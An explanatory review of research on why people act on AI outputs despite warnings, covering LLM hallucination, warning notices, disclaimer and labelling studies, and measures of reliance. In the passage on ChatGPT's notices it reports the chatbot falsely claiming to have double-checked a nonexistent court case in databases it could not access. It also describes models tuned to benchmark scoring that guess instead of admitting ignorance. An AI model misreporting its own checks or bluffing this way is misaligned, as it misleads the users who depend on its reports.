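# Why people rely on AI outputs after being warned that they are poor: rule-based systems, language models and image generators

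## Three kinds of AI system and the claim about their users

People use diagnoses, answers, pictures and recommendations produced by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of these outputs are wrong. The companies that offer the systems often say so. The chatbot ChatGPT, for example, displays a standard notice that it can make mistakes. People who have seen such a notice still sometimes act on a wrong output. A common, stronger claim is that people in general follow AI systems uncritically, even when they know the systems are unreliable. Whether that is true depends a good deal on the system, the warning, and what the person did between reading the output and acting on it.

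The name "AI" covers technologies with little in common. Symbolic systems follow rules that people wrote, large language models predict text, and diffusion models turn random noise into pictures. They go wrong in different ways, and how likely a user is to notice an error depends on the system.

### Symbolic systems

A symbolic system, or GOFAI (short for "good old-fashioned AI"), holds some facts about a case and a list of if-then rules. It looks for a rule whose conditions match the facts, adds that rule's conclusion to the facts, and looks again. Suppose a clinic runs a program with two rules:

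1. IF the resting heart rate is below 50 beats a minute, THEN the heart rate is low.
2. IF the heart rate is low AND the patient reports tiredness, THEN recommend a heart specialist.

A nurse enters a heart rate of 44 and ticks "tired". Rule 1 adds the fact that the heart rate is low. Both conditions of rule 2 are now met, so the program shows the recommendation. The same entries always give the same result, and the program can print the rules it used.

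If the patient is a marathon runner two days after a race, the referral is probably needless, because endurance training lowers the resting heart rate and races tire people out. The program is working as written, but its writers had ordinary patients in mind and included no exception for athletes. Symbolic systems typically fail this way, when a sensible rule is applied to a case outside its scope. The needless referral looks the same on the screen as a sound one, so only someone who reads the rules and knows enough about hearts to notice that the exception is missing would see the fault.

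### Large language models

Developers train a large language model (LLM) on a very large body of writing, split into words and pieces of words. They adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the piece that comes next. To produce text, the model computes a probability for every piece in its vocabulary. The program then picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The capital of Australia is", the word "Canberra" might get 95% and "Sydney" 3%. A second stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Many current products also let the model search the web or work through a problem before it replies.

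The typical failure is a hallucination, which is plausible generated content that is false or has no source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation has a part for each stage of training. For the first stage they prove a theorem. Producing true statements is in a sense harder than judging whether a given statement is true, so a model that would often misjudge must also often produce falsehoods:

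$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong. Err with the subscript iiv is the model's error rate on the yes-or-no question "Is it valid?", asked about an even mix of true statements and random plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after the first stage. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, nothing in that text distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The yes-or-no error rate is then one half, and the bound is 1 − 1/364 if δ is negligible, so a model that names a date for this person will almost always be wrong. A related result implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least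 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage.

Errors should therefore be more common for obscure facts, and *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found this pattern in at least one domain. When asked who wrote an academic paper, models invented authors more often if the paper had fewer citations, and this held across disciplines.

The argument about post-training is looser and concerns how tests are scored. Most tests of LLMs give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and zero if it says "I don't know", so developers who tune models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that post-training also introduces errors because it draws on human raters, who tend to prefer answers that agree with them. It also cites a proof by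 Xu and colleagues (2024) that no LLM can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof doesn't establish how often errors happen, so the rate could still be very low.

Readers usually can't tell from the text of an answer alone that it is wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), in a review of how people use chatbots, points out that correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. An answer that opens with "I am not sure, but" gives the reader a reason to check. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the word "hallucination" for confident errors that lack this cue. In its survey of 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination, 23 said that one should separate confident error from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their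 own work had done so.

Kim and colleagues also divide the confident errors into "semantic illusions", where some rewording of the question brings out the right answer, and "confabulations", where none does. A user may expose an illusion by rewording the question, but needs an outside source to detect a confabulation.

Some errors are subtler than an invented date. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found reliable answers to many of them, but several models presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. This is the same problem the marathon runner had, except that a chatbot has no written rule for anyone to inspect.

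LLMs in 2026 make errors much less often than those of 2023. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely fabricate citations, though some still do. Part of the improvement came with earlier models. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on, 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5 in its "thinking" version.

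The errors that remain look like the correct answers around them. Kim and colleagues note that as models get better at indicating when they lack an answer, the mistakes left over are mostly stated confidently. Such errors also appear in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. This is consistent with falling error rates, because a small error rate still produces many errors when models are used heavily, and not everybody uses the best model.

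Older evidence about LLMs is hard to use because the models change quickly. Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about LLMs and judged that 22 had expired and 17 had weakened. They retested models rather than people, so a 2023 experiment on how users treated a chatbot's errors may well still hold for users. But a warning that was accurate in 2023 may now overstate the risk, and ignoring it may be more reasonable than it seems.

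### Diffusion models

A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, learns from captioned pictures. During training, its developers add known amounts of random noise to each picture, and the model learns to estimate that noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise the model estimates, often for a few dozen steps, until a clean picture is left. At every step, a numerical encoding of the user's prompt steers the estimate towards pictures that fit the words. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image and expands the result at the end.

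An image generator has to supply many details that the prompt leaves out. Someone who types "Roman soldiers on Hadrian's Wall in winter" hasn't specified the buckles, the shield emblems or the cut of the stone, so the model fills them in with whatever is typical of its training pictures. Invented visual detail is the typical failure of these systems. Some of these errors are obvious, such as the six-fingered hands and garbled lettering of early generators, but only an archaeologist would notice a wrong buckle.

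A picture also has no equivalent of "I am not sure, but", and an image generator has no rules to print. Whether a picture is poor depends on its use. The same picture of soldiers may be fine on a party invitation but misleading in a school textbook.

### The claim as four conditions

To say that somebody relied uncritically on an AI system despite a warning is to say four things at once:

1. The user had received a warning.
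2. The output was poor.
3. The user relied on it, that is, let it settle or shift a decision.
4. The user skipped the checking that the warning called for.

Suppose a school secretary asks a chatbot how long a child with chickenpox must stay at home. A notice beside the chat window says that the chatbot gets health rules wrong and that users should check its answers against the health authority's page. The chatbot answers "two days", which is too short. The secretary emails "two days" to the parents without opening the page, so all four conditions hold.

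The first condition fails if there is no notice and the secretary has no other reason to think the chatbot unreliable. The parents still get bad advice, but the secretary has not ignored any reason to doubt it. The second fails if the chatbot correctly answers that the child should stay at home until the blisters crust over, because the secretary's carelessness then does no harm. The third fails if the secretary finds two days hard to believe and tells the parents to ring their doctor instead, because the secretary has not relied on the output, even though nobody checked anything. The fourth fails if the secretary opens the health authority's page, misreads it and then sends the email, because that is a mistake but not an uncritical one.

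The distinctions follow Blanchard and colleagues, who separate skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). They also separate attempted from successful verification, so the secretary who misread the page is classified differently from the one who never looked. A person can be skeptical and still rely on the answer, or reject it without verifying anything.

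There is little evidence on the fourth condition. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies of people working with AI. All 18 examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When a study reports only that warned users followed a wrong answer, the reader cannot tell whether they ignored the warning or heeded it and failed to find the error. Some warnings add to the problem because they do not specify what to check, so the secretary who reads that the system "can make mistakes" still does not know which page to open.

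### The standard experiment

Most laboratory evidence on the first three conditions comes from one design, the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995 to study advice between people. The participant is the judge, and in the newer studies an AI system is the advisor. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them and rated their own confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to identify the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read the explanation. Finally, they made the prediction again and rated their confidence again.

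Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that without the first answer, a researcher cannot distinguish a person who followed the AI from one who already agreed with it. With numerical answers, the researcher can also see how far a person moved. Somebody who first says 100, sees advice of 160 and ends at 130 has moved half the way to the advice. This share is called the weight of advice.

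In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants chose a pension portfolio, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their choice. Of all participants, 81% revised. Here too, those who revised made about half of the suggested change, and 95% of them moved in the recommended direction. The experiment had no human advisor for comparison, but older studies with human advisors point the same way. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people in judge-advisor studies tend to give advice less weight than their own first opinion. This is some evidence against the broadest form of the claim, because it suggests that people who have already committed to an answer don't usually hand the decision over.

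To test a warning, the experimenter shows it to a random half of the participants, makes some of the advice wrong, and compares how often each half follows the wrong advice. The experimenter also needs to compare how often each half follows the correct advice, because a warning that makes people reject all advice has not helped them spot errors.

The design suits a program that returns a number or a yes or no better than it suits an LLM, whose answer may run to several paragraphs and be partly right. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that the few studies of reliance on LLMs have mostly used true-or-false judgements of factual statements. Checking is even harder to measure, because participants with no source to consult cannot verify anything, however skeptical the warning has made them. Liu and colleagues, whose 2026 study Blanchard and colleagues review, came closer to measuring it by planting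 false information in an LLM's answers and logging what 77 people did with those answers during quizzes, article summaries and trip planning. The heaviest overreliers often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the initial reading of the task.

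## What counts as being warned

AI companies attach many notices to their products, and people loosely call most of them warnings. Some contain no information about quality, and others mention errors without giving the reader any idea where to look.

### Six kinds of notice

Take a phone app that names mushrooms from photographs. Its maker could attach any of six notices:

| Kind of notice | Wording in the mushroom app | What a forager learns |
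|---|---|---|
| Provenance label | "Identified by AI" | Where the name came from |
| General warning | "Identifications can be wrong" | Errors happen, at an unknown rate |
| Stated error rate | "Wrong for 8 photos in 100" | How often errors happen overall |
| Description of where the system fails | "Often takes young death caps for puffballs" | Which names to check |
| Doubt inside an answer | "Probably a puffball, but the photo does not show the inside" | This particular name is shaky |
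| Limit on use | "Not for deciding what to eat" | Which uses the maker rules out |

A forager who sees the provenance label "Identified by AI" and trusts the mushroom's name has not ignored a warning about quality, since an AI system may well recognise mushrooms better than most people do. A general warning that AI can make mistakes does concern quality, but it is equally true of an app that errs once in ten photos and one that errs once in ten thousand.

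The stated error rate and the description of failures are both specific warnings, and a forager may need both. Suppose the maker tests the app on 900 photos of common, harmless mushrooms and 100 photos of poisonous lookalikes, and it misnames 30 of the common ones and 50 of the lookalikes. That is 80 errors in 1,000 photos, so "8 in 100" is accurate. But the app is wrong about half the lookalikes. A forager who knows only the overall rate might sensibly accept a name they would have checked if they had read the description of failures.

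A mushroom identification app can express doubt within each answer, and how much it expresses can vary from one mushroom to the next. This helps to the extent that the app expresses more doubt when it names a mushroom wrongly than when it names one correctly. If "I may be wrong" appears under every name, it is only a general warning repeated in each answer.

A system's maker may prohibit a use simply to avoid being sued, so the prohibition does not necessarily reflect how well the system performs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes OpenAI's October 2025 rewording of its rules on legal and medical advice as protection against liability. ChatGPT continued to draft contracts for people who asked. Someone who ignores such a prohibition has broken a rule, but has not necessarily ignored evidence that the output is poor.

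The kind of warning seems to matter. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while the evidence for describing where a system fails was more promising but limited.

### The wording of real notices

The notices in chat windows are mostly general warnings. ChatGPT's read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." in 2025, according to Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong*. The notice in HuggingChat, a chatbot that runs openly available models, read "Generated content may be inaccurate or false" in February 2024, according to a screenshot in Microsoft's *Hugging Chat*. Neither notice contains a number or names a topic, and only ChatGPT's includes an instruction to check.

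OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's notice several times. During the early research preview, it warned users that the system might produce incorrect information and was "not intended to give advice" (the screen is reproduced in *Appendix 2*). This combined a general warning with a limit on use. By 2023 the notice was "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Willison, a software developer, called this a massive understatement, because ChatGPT also invented details to support its first error. In one exchange, it wrote that it had double-checked a non-existent court case in legal databases, which it could not access.

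OpenAI describes ChatGPT's typical errors more specifically in a help article, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, but users have to look for it. The errors listed include wrong dates and definitions, made-up quotations and references, and overconfident answers to ambiguous questions. The article advises people to treat ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract that users accept, adds that nobody should rely on output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". The word "sole" still allows a good deal of reliance, since a user who checks ChatGPT's answer against one other source has kept to the rule.

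Office Watch quotes a clause from Microsoft's terms for its Copilot chatbot: "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only. It can make mistakes". It notes that the clause applies to individuals and not to business customers. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* reports that Microsoft conceded the clause needed updating after it drew ridicule in the spring of 2026. It would be harsh to call someone uncritical for ignoring a limit that Microsoft itself considered outdated.

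The relevant text for Stable Diffusion is in its model card. *Getty v Stability AI Appendix A* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), the glossary to a British judgment, defines a model card as a short, standardised document with detailed information about a model. The card for an early version, *Stable Diffusion v1-1*, lists the system's failures, including that it "cannot render legible text" and does not achieve perfect photorealism. A user can see both faults in the picture.

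The card for a later version, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*, includes a limit on use that covers less visible faults. It says the developers did not train the model to give "factual or true representations" of people or events, so making such content is out of scope. Yet in Microsoft's model catalogue, the same card lists education, training and publishing among the primary uses. Illustrating a history textbook with Roman soldiers could therefore be both a primary use and out of scope. The card is also written for people who download and run the model, so pupils who use the textbook will see the pictures without the card.

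### Disclaimers in answers to medical questions

Some chatbot answers include their own disclaimer, typically that the model is an AI and not qualified to give medical advice. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often such disclaimers appear. They collected 500 medical questions of the kind patients type into search engines and 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions. In early 2025 they submitted each item three times to models dating from 2022 to 2025.

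For the written questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can also do serious harm.

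Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers for medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Two of the four 2025 models gave no disclaimers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them for 3.1% of skin images and no other images. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A plain average over the four models is about 10%, and the same method reproduces the reported 0.97% for written questions. The rate for images therefore probably fell by closer to half, and Gemini gave nearly all of the remaining disclaimers.

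The counting rule was also strict, since an answer that advised the patient to see a doctor did not count as carrying a disclaimer unless the model also stated its own limits. The researchers used the models through their APIs, which do not show the notices that appear in the consumer apps. A patient who got one of the "bare" answers in an app could still have seen a general warning on the screen and advice to see a doctor in the answer.

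Sharma and colleagues regard the decline in disclaimers as a danger to patients, but their own data suggest that part of it may be less worrying. Across the image models, those with higher diagnostic accuracy gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), which is roughly what should happen if disclaimers are to reflect quality. Within a model, though, high-risk images, such as mammograms that strongly suggested cancer, drew more disclaimers than low-risk ones. A disclaimer added because the disease is serious doesn't indicate whether the model has read the image correctly.

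The count ends with models from early 2025, which their makers have since replaced, so it does not give the rate for current models. People who acted on bad medical answers in that period were much less likely than users of GPT-3.5 in 2022 to have had a disclaimer in the answer itself, which affects how to judge them.

### Authorship labels are not quality warnings

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment, run in July 2024, that is easy to misread as a case of ignored warnings. According to Hedrih's *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (2026), 92% of participants believed the label on a political message, and the label made no difference to how much the message persuaded them.

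In one experiment, 1,601 Americans each read a short text by the model GPT-4o on one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the text, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not name an author to the rest. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. The texts moved their ratings by an average of 9.74 points. The group with the AI label moved 0.11 points more than the group with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. If the AI label weakened the message, it probably reduced the total effect by less than a fifth. The 92% figure covers the AI and human labels together, and the preprint gives 94.6% for the AI label alone.

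None of these readers ignored a warning about quality, because the label described the author as an "expert" model, which is if anything a recommendation. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the texts by hand, so careful readers had fewer left to find. The quality of an argument for paying athletes depends on its reasons, whoever wrote it. A reader who believes a machine wrote the text and still finds it convincing may have thought about it carefully.

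Other experiments have found that AI labels do reduce persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one, especially if the label called the human an expert. It also reports that disclosing the AI author had little effect for messages tailored to the reader's personality.

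Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared labels with different wordings. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw the post without a label, while others saw it with a small banner underneath, whose text varied. Participants then said how likely they were to share or respond to the post, did an unrelated task, and rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

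Every label reduced belief, but by different amounts. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. One label in the second experiment, stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people, lowered it by 0.34. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and a drop of 0.34 to about its 37th. These shifts are modest, but they suggest that people take some notice of labels.

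This experiment does not show people disregarding a warning about an AI system either. Participants had not asked an AI for anything, and the stronger labels concerned a single post, not the reliability of the program that made the image. Because every image was misleading, the experiment also could not measure whether labels helped people tell misleading images from accurate ones. A label that made people doubt all pictures equally would have produced the same results. AI labels may do this, since Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling news headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate whether or not they were true.

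### From the notice to the decision

Even a good warning changes what users do only if they notice it, understand it, believe it, remember it at the right moment and act on it. If 80% of the users who reach each of these five steps complete it, only about 33% (0.8⁵) act on the warning.

Someone who never saw the warning, or misunderstood it, did not knowingly rely on an unreliable system. If an experiment finds that a warning had no effect, that result alone doesn't show whether participants missed the warning, misunderstood it, or knew the system was unreliable and relied on it anyway.

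Many users probably don't notice warnings. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants admitted that they had missed the banner at first glance, although they had only one post to look at. Warnings in documents are noticed even less. Microsoft had last updated the Copilot terms in October 2025, and in April 2026 Windows Latest (2026) credited Reddit users with first noticing the entertainment clause. In chat products, notices most commonly appear under the text box, according to *AI patterns library*, a collection of examples from the design company TechMagic. Based on a designer's judgement rather than a test, it recommends putting the notice beside the buttons for copying an answer, where users are already looking.

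People can misread both the presence and the absence of a label. Wittenberg and colleagues asked participants how much each label had helped them judge whether the content was true. On average, participants said that every label had helped at least somewhat, even "AI-Generated", which doesn't indicate whether content is true. So people treated a label about where content came from as a warning about its quality. Wittenberg and colleagues also caution that labelling only some content might encourage the opposite mistake of assuming that unlabelled content must be authentic.

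Whether users believe a warning depends partly on what else the company tells them. Blanchard and colleagues observe that the organisation that posts a disclaimer also advertises the system, and that advertising it as reliable or already vetted encourages people to treat its answers as checked. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, with a $193,000 penalty, for advertising its chatbot as the equivalent of a human lawyer without evidence. A customer who believed the advertisement over the small print was mistaken, but was relying on the company's own claim.

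People can also forget a warning, or become so used to it that they stop responding, which psychologists call habituation. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the labels still affected belief after the short delay created by the unrelated task. The experiments could not test repetition because each person saw one unfamiliar label once, but the researchers cite earlier studies suggesting that labels become less effective over time and with repeated exposure. If that holds for chatbots, results from first encounters will overstate the effect of a permanent notice, such as the sentence regular ChatGPT users see every day.

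A permanent notice may also lose its effect on users who still read it, because it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. At the error rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5's "thinking" version, a user who carefully checked twenty answers would find a serious error in about one, and would reasonably conclude that the notice is a poor guide to when checking is worthwhile. This is hard for an observer to distinguish from habituation, but the remedies differ. A new colour or position might regain the attention of a user who has stopped seeing the notice, but it would do little for one who has learned that the notice does not indicate which answers are wrong.

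A warning can change what people believe without changing what they do, even after a single exposure. In both of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the "AI-Generated" label made people believe the post less but had no clear effect on how likely they said they were to share, like or comment on it, or to look for more information. In the first experiment, labels that did not mention AI reduced people's stated likelihood of sharing, liking and looking for more information. Sharing is an imperfect measure of reliance, because people also share pictures they find funny but do not believe. The result for information-seeking is more telling, because looking for more information is close to what a warning is meant to prompt, and doubting the post did not lead people to do more of it.

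## Trust, reliance and overreliance

A person can doubt an AI system and still do what it recommends. Trust is an attitude, how strongly a person believes the system will be right, while reliance is a behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that trust guides people's intention to rely on a system but does not determine what they do, because people also rely on systems to save time, reduce their workload or find out what the system can do. A translator who considers machine translation poor may still start from a machine draft when short of time.

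A survey showing that people distrust chatbots is therefore weak evidence that they disregard what chatbots tell them.

### Investors who preferred human advice

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, compared people's attitudes to AI advice with their use of it. They ran three experiments with more than 1,250 people and published the results in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, a Russian news report whose title means "Do you hate neural networks?", describes the procedure. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or from an AI, and most chose a person. They then studied some investments and provisionally decided how much to put in. Next, the researchers randomly assigned them a recommendation from a human or an AI advisor, after which they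 could change the amount. They stood to win or lose real money. In all three experiments, the AI's recommendations changed the amounts people invested about as much as the human ones did.

The preference for people may have been mild. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023), an early poster on two such experiments with 138 and 578 people, measured this preference on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI advisor) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average was 56.78, close to indifference. Over the 32 rounds of the first experiment, participants moved an average of 43% of the way from their first investment to the recommended one, whichever kind of advisor they had. The second experiment, with 26 rounds, replicated this.

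Preferring a human advisor is also different from distrusting an AI one. Someone can prefer trains to buses and still think buses are safe. In the poster, people's stated intention to take advice from each source was a better predictor of what they did than their preference between the two. But people who strongly preferred one kind of advisor did give its advice more weight.

Better evidence comes from the only one of Musso and Kappes's three experiments that examined trust itself. According to Antipov, participants who trusted AI less chose a human advisor more readily, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. The researchers suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little bearing on a particular piece of advice. For example, resenting AI for threatening jobs is no reason to think less of its advice on a bond fund. Kappes thinks this helps explain why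 worry about AI is growing in Britain and the United States even as more people use it, and why younger people use it more than older people despite viewing it more negatively.

Antipov concludes that the results cast doubt on the idea that scepticism protects people from manipulation. The experiments do not support so broad a conclusion. Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's recommendations were accurate or profitable, so following them may have been sensible. Participants who distrust AI in general also have not learned how often this advisor errs, as they would from a specific warning.

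Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, found an even wider gap between choosing an advisor and following one. In three experiments with 1,176 people and money at stake, participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more than those of a financial professional, yet most picked the professional when given the choice. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) found no general preference for human over automated advisors in trust or investment behaviour, though its participants were not investing their own money.

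Earlier work on simpler algorithms gave reason to expect results like these. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments, with tasks such as forecasting the popularity of songs, in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Researchers asked to predict the outcome had expected the opposite. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, a conference abstract, likewise reports that judge-advisor experiments have produced little evidence that people prefer human advice to more accurate algorithmic advice.

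However, the source of advice does sometimes affect how far people follow it. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* summarises a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, in which people clearly preferred human advice when they had to act on it but had no such preference when they were only judging it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave customers of a large European savings bank investment advice from either an AI alone or an AI and a human together. HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025) reports that human involvement made the advice more persuasive.

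Trust can also predict reliance. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, describes research by Shaw and Nave in which people who trusted AI more followed it more. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports an experiment in which people tried to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones. Those with more positive attitudes to AI did worse, but only when their guidance came from an AI rather than a human. Because attitudes predict reliance only in some settings, researchers studying reliance have to measure it directly.

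### Measures of reliance

For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

The average weight people give to advice doesn't show how often they follow it or how far. Musso and Kappes's average of 0.43 would result if everyone moved 43% of the way toward the advice every time, or if people adopted it completely in 43 rounds out of 100 and ignored it in the other 57.

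Nor can anyone tell from the number alone whether people moved too far. Take a task with a true answer, such as guessing the weight of a pumpkin. If the person's and the system's errors are independent and neither tends to guess high or low, the weight that makes the expected squared error smallest is

$$w^{*} = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_s^2}$$

where σ²ₚ is the person's average squared error and σ²ₛ the system's. Two equally good guessers should meet in the middle. A weight of 0.43 would be exactly right for a system whose average squared error is about a third larger than the person's own. Giving substantial weight to a somewhat worse advisor is often good practice, because independent errors partly cancel.

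When the answers are distinct options, there is no halfway point, and researchers count switches instead:

$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{disagreements after which the person adopts the system's answer}}{\text{all disagreements}}$$

Weight of advice and the switch rate both ignore whether the advice was any good. Two further rates bring that in:

$$\text{acceptance of wrong advice} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs that the person follows}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}$$

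$$\text{rejection of right advice} = \frac{\text{right outputs that the person does not follow}}{\text{all right outputs}}$$

Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, use the complements of these rates. Their "correct self-reliance" is the share of wrong outputs that users disagree with, and their "correct AI reliance" is the share of right outputs that users agree with. Either rate by itself can mislead. In a 2023 experiment by Goyal and colleagues that the review describes, people agreed with 61% of a system's wrong answers, but with only 47% when they also saw background information about the question. This means they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones only if their agreement with right answers did not fall by as much.

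People's answers also match some wrong advice even when they don't rely on it. On two-option questions, a person who is right 70% of the time and never looks at the system's answers will still agree with about 30% of its wrong ones, because they make the same mistakes on their own. Counting only the cases where the person's initial answer differed from the system's excludes these matches.

### Two senses of overreliance

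People use "overreliance" to mean either following an output that is wrong or following a system more than the available evidence justifies, whether or not the output is wrong. Passi and colleagues take this distinction from Fok and Weld (2023), who call the two approaches "outcome-graded" and "strategy-graded", respectively.

Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who defers to the system is making a sensible decision. Under the outcome-graded definition, however, the same decision is overreliance when the system is wrong. This happens in about one disagreement in 67,000 if the question has two options and the errors are independent. Conversely, someone who bets their savings on a coin toss and wins has followed a correct output by luck, without a good reason to follow it.

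According to Passi and colleagues, most studies judge reliance by outcome, since the experimenter knows which outputs were wrong. This is a reasonable way to measure harm. But when a writer reports that people "overrelied" on a system because they accepted many wrong answers, readers may think the people were foolish or careless. Whether they were depends on what they could know about the system's accuracy and their own.

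### When following an unreliable system makes sense

Suppose a person answers two-option questions and is right 70% of the time. A system answers the same questions, and its errors are independent of the person's. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. Write *p* for the person's accuracy and *q* for the system's. The chance that the system is the one that is right is

$$P(\text{system right} \mid \text{they disagree}) = \frac{q(1-p)}{q(1-p) + p(1-q)}$$

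If the system is right 60% of the time and the person 70%, then in 100 questions the system will be right and the person wrong about 18 times (0.6 × 0.3), and the person will be right and the system wrong about 28 times (0.7 × 0.4). The system is right in 18 of these 46 disagreements, or 39%, so the person should not switch to the system's answer.

If the system is right 80% of the time, it is right in 24 of 38 disagreements, or 63%. Switching to its answer is then reasonable, although one output in five is wrong.

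The percentages assume that the person and the system make errors independently, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption. If they tend to get the same hard questions wrong, they disagree less often, and the more accurate of them is still right in most of the disagreements. When there are two options and no other information, the person should choose their own answer or the system's according to which of them is right more often.

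The table shows how four people, each right 70% of the time on their own, would do over 100 questions with the system that is right 80% of the time. The middle columns include only questions where the person and the system disagree.

| What the person does after a disagreement | Switches (of 38) | Wrong advice accepted (of 14) | Right advice rejected (of 24) | Final answers right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
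| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 24 | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 19 | 7 | 12 | 75 |
| Always switches | 38 | 14 | 0 | 80 |
| Can often tell when the system is wrong | 22 | 4 | 6 | 84 |

The person who always switches at these disagreements accepts every piece of wrong advice, but still outscores everyone except the person who can tell right advice from wrong. A researcher who looked only at wrong outputs would mistakenly rank the person who always switches below the one who never does, who accepts no wrong advice but gets the worst score.

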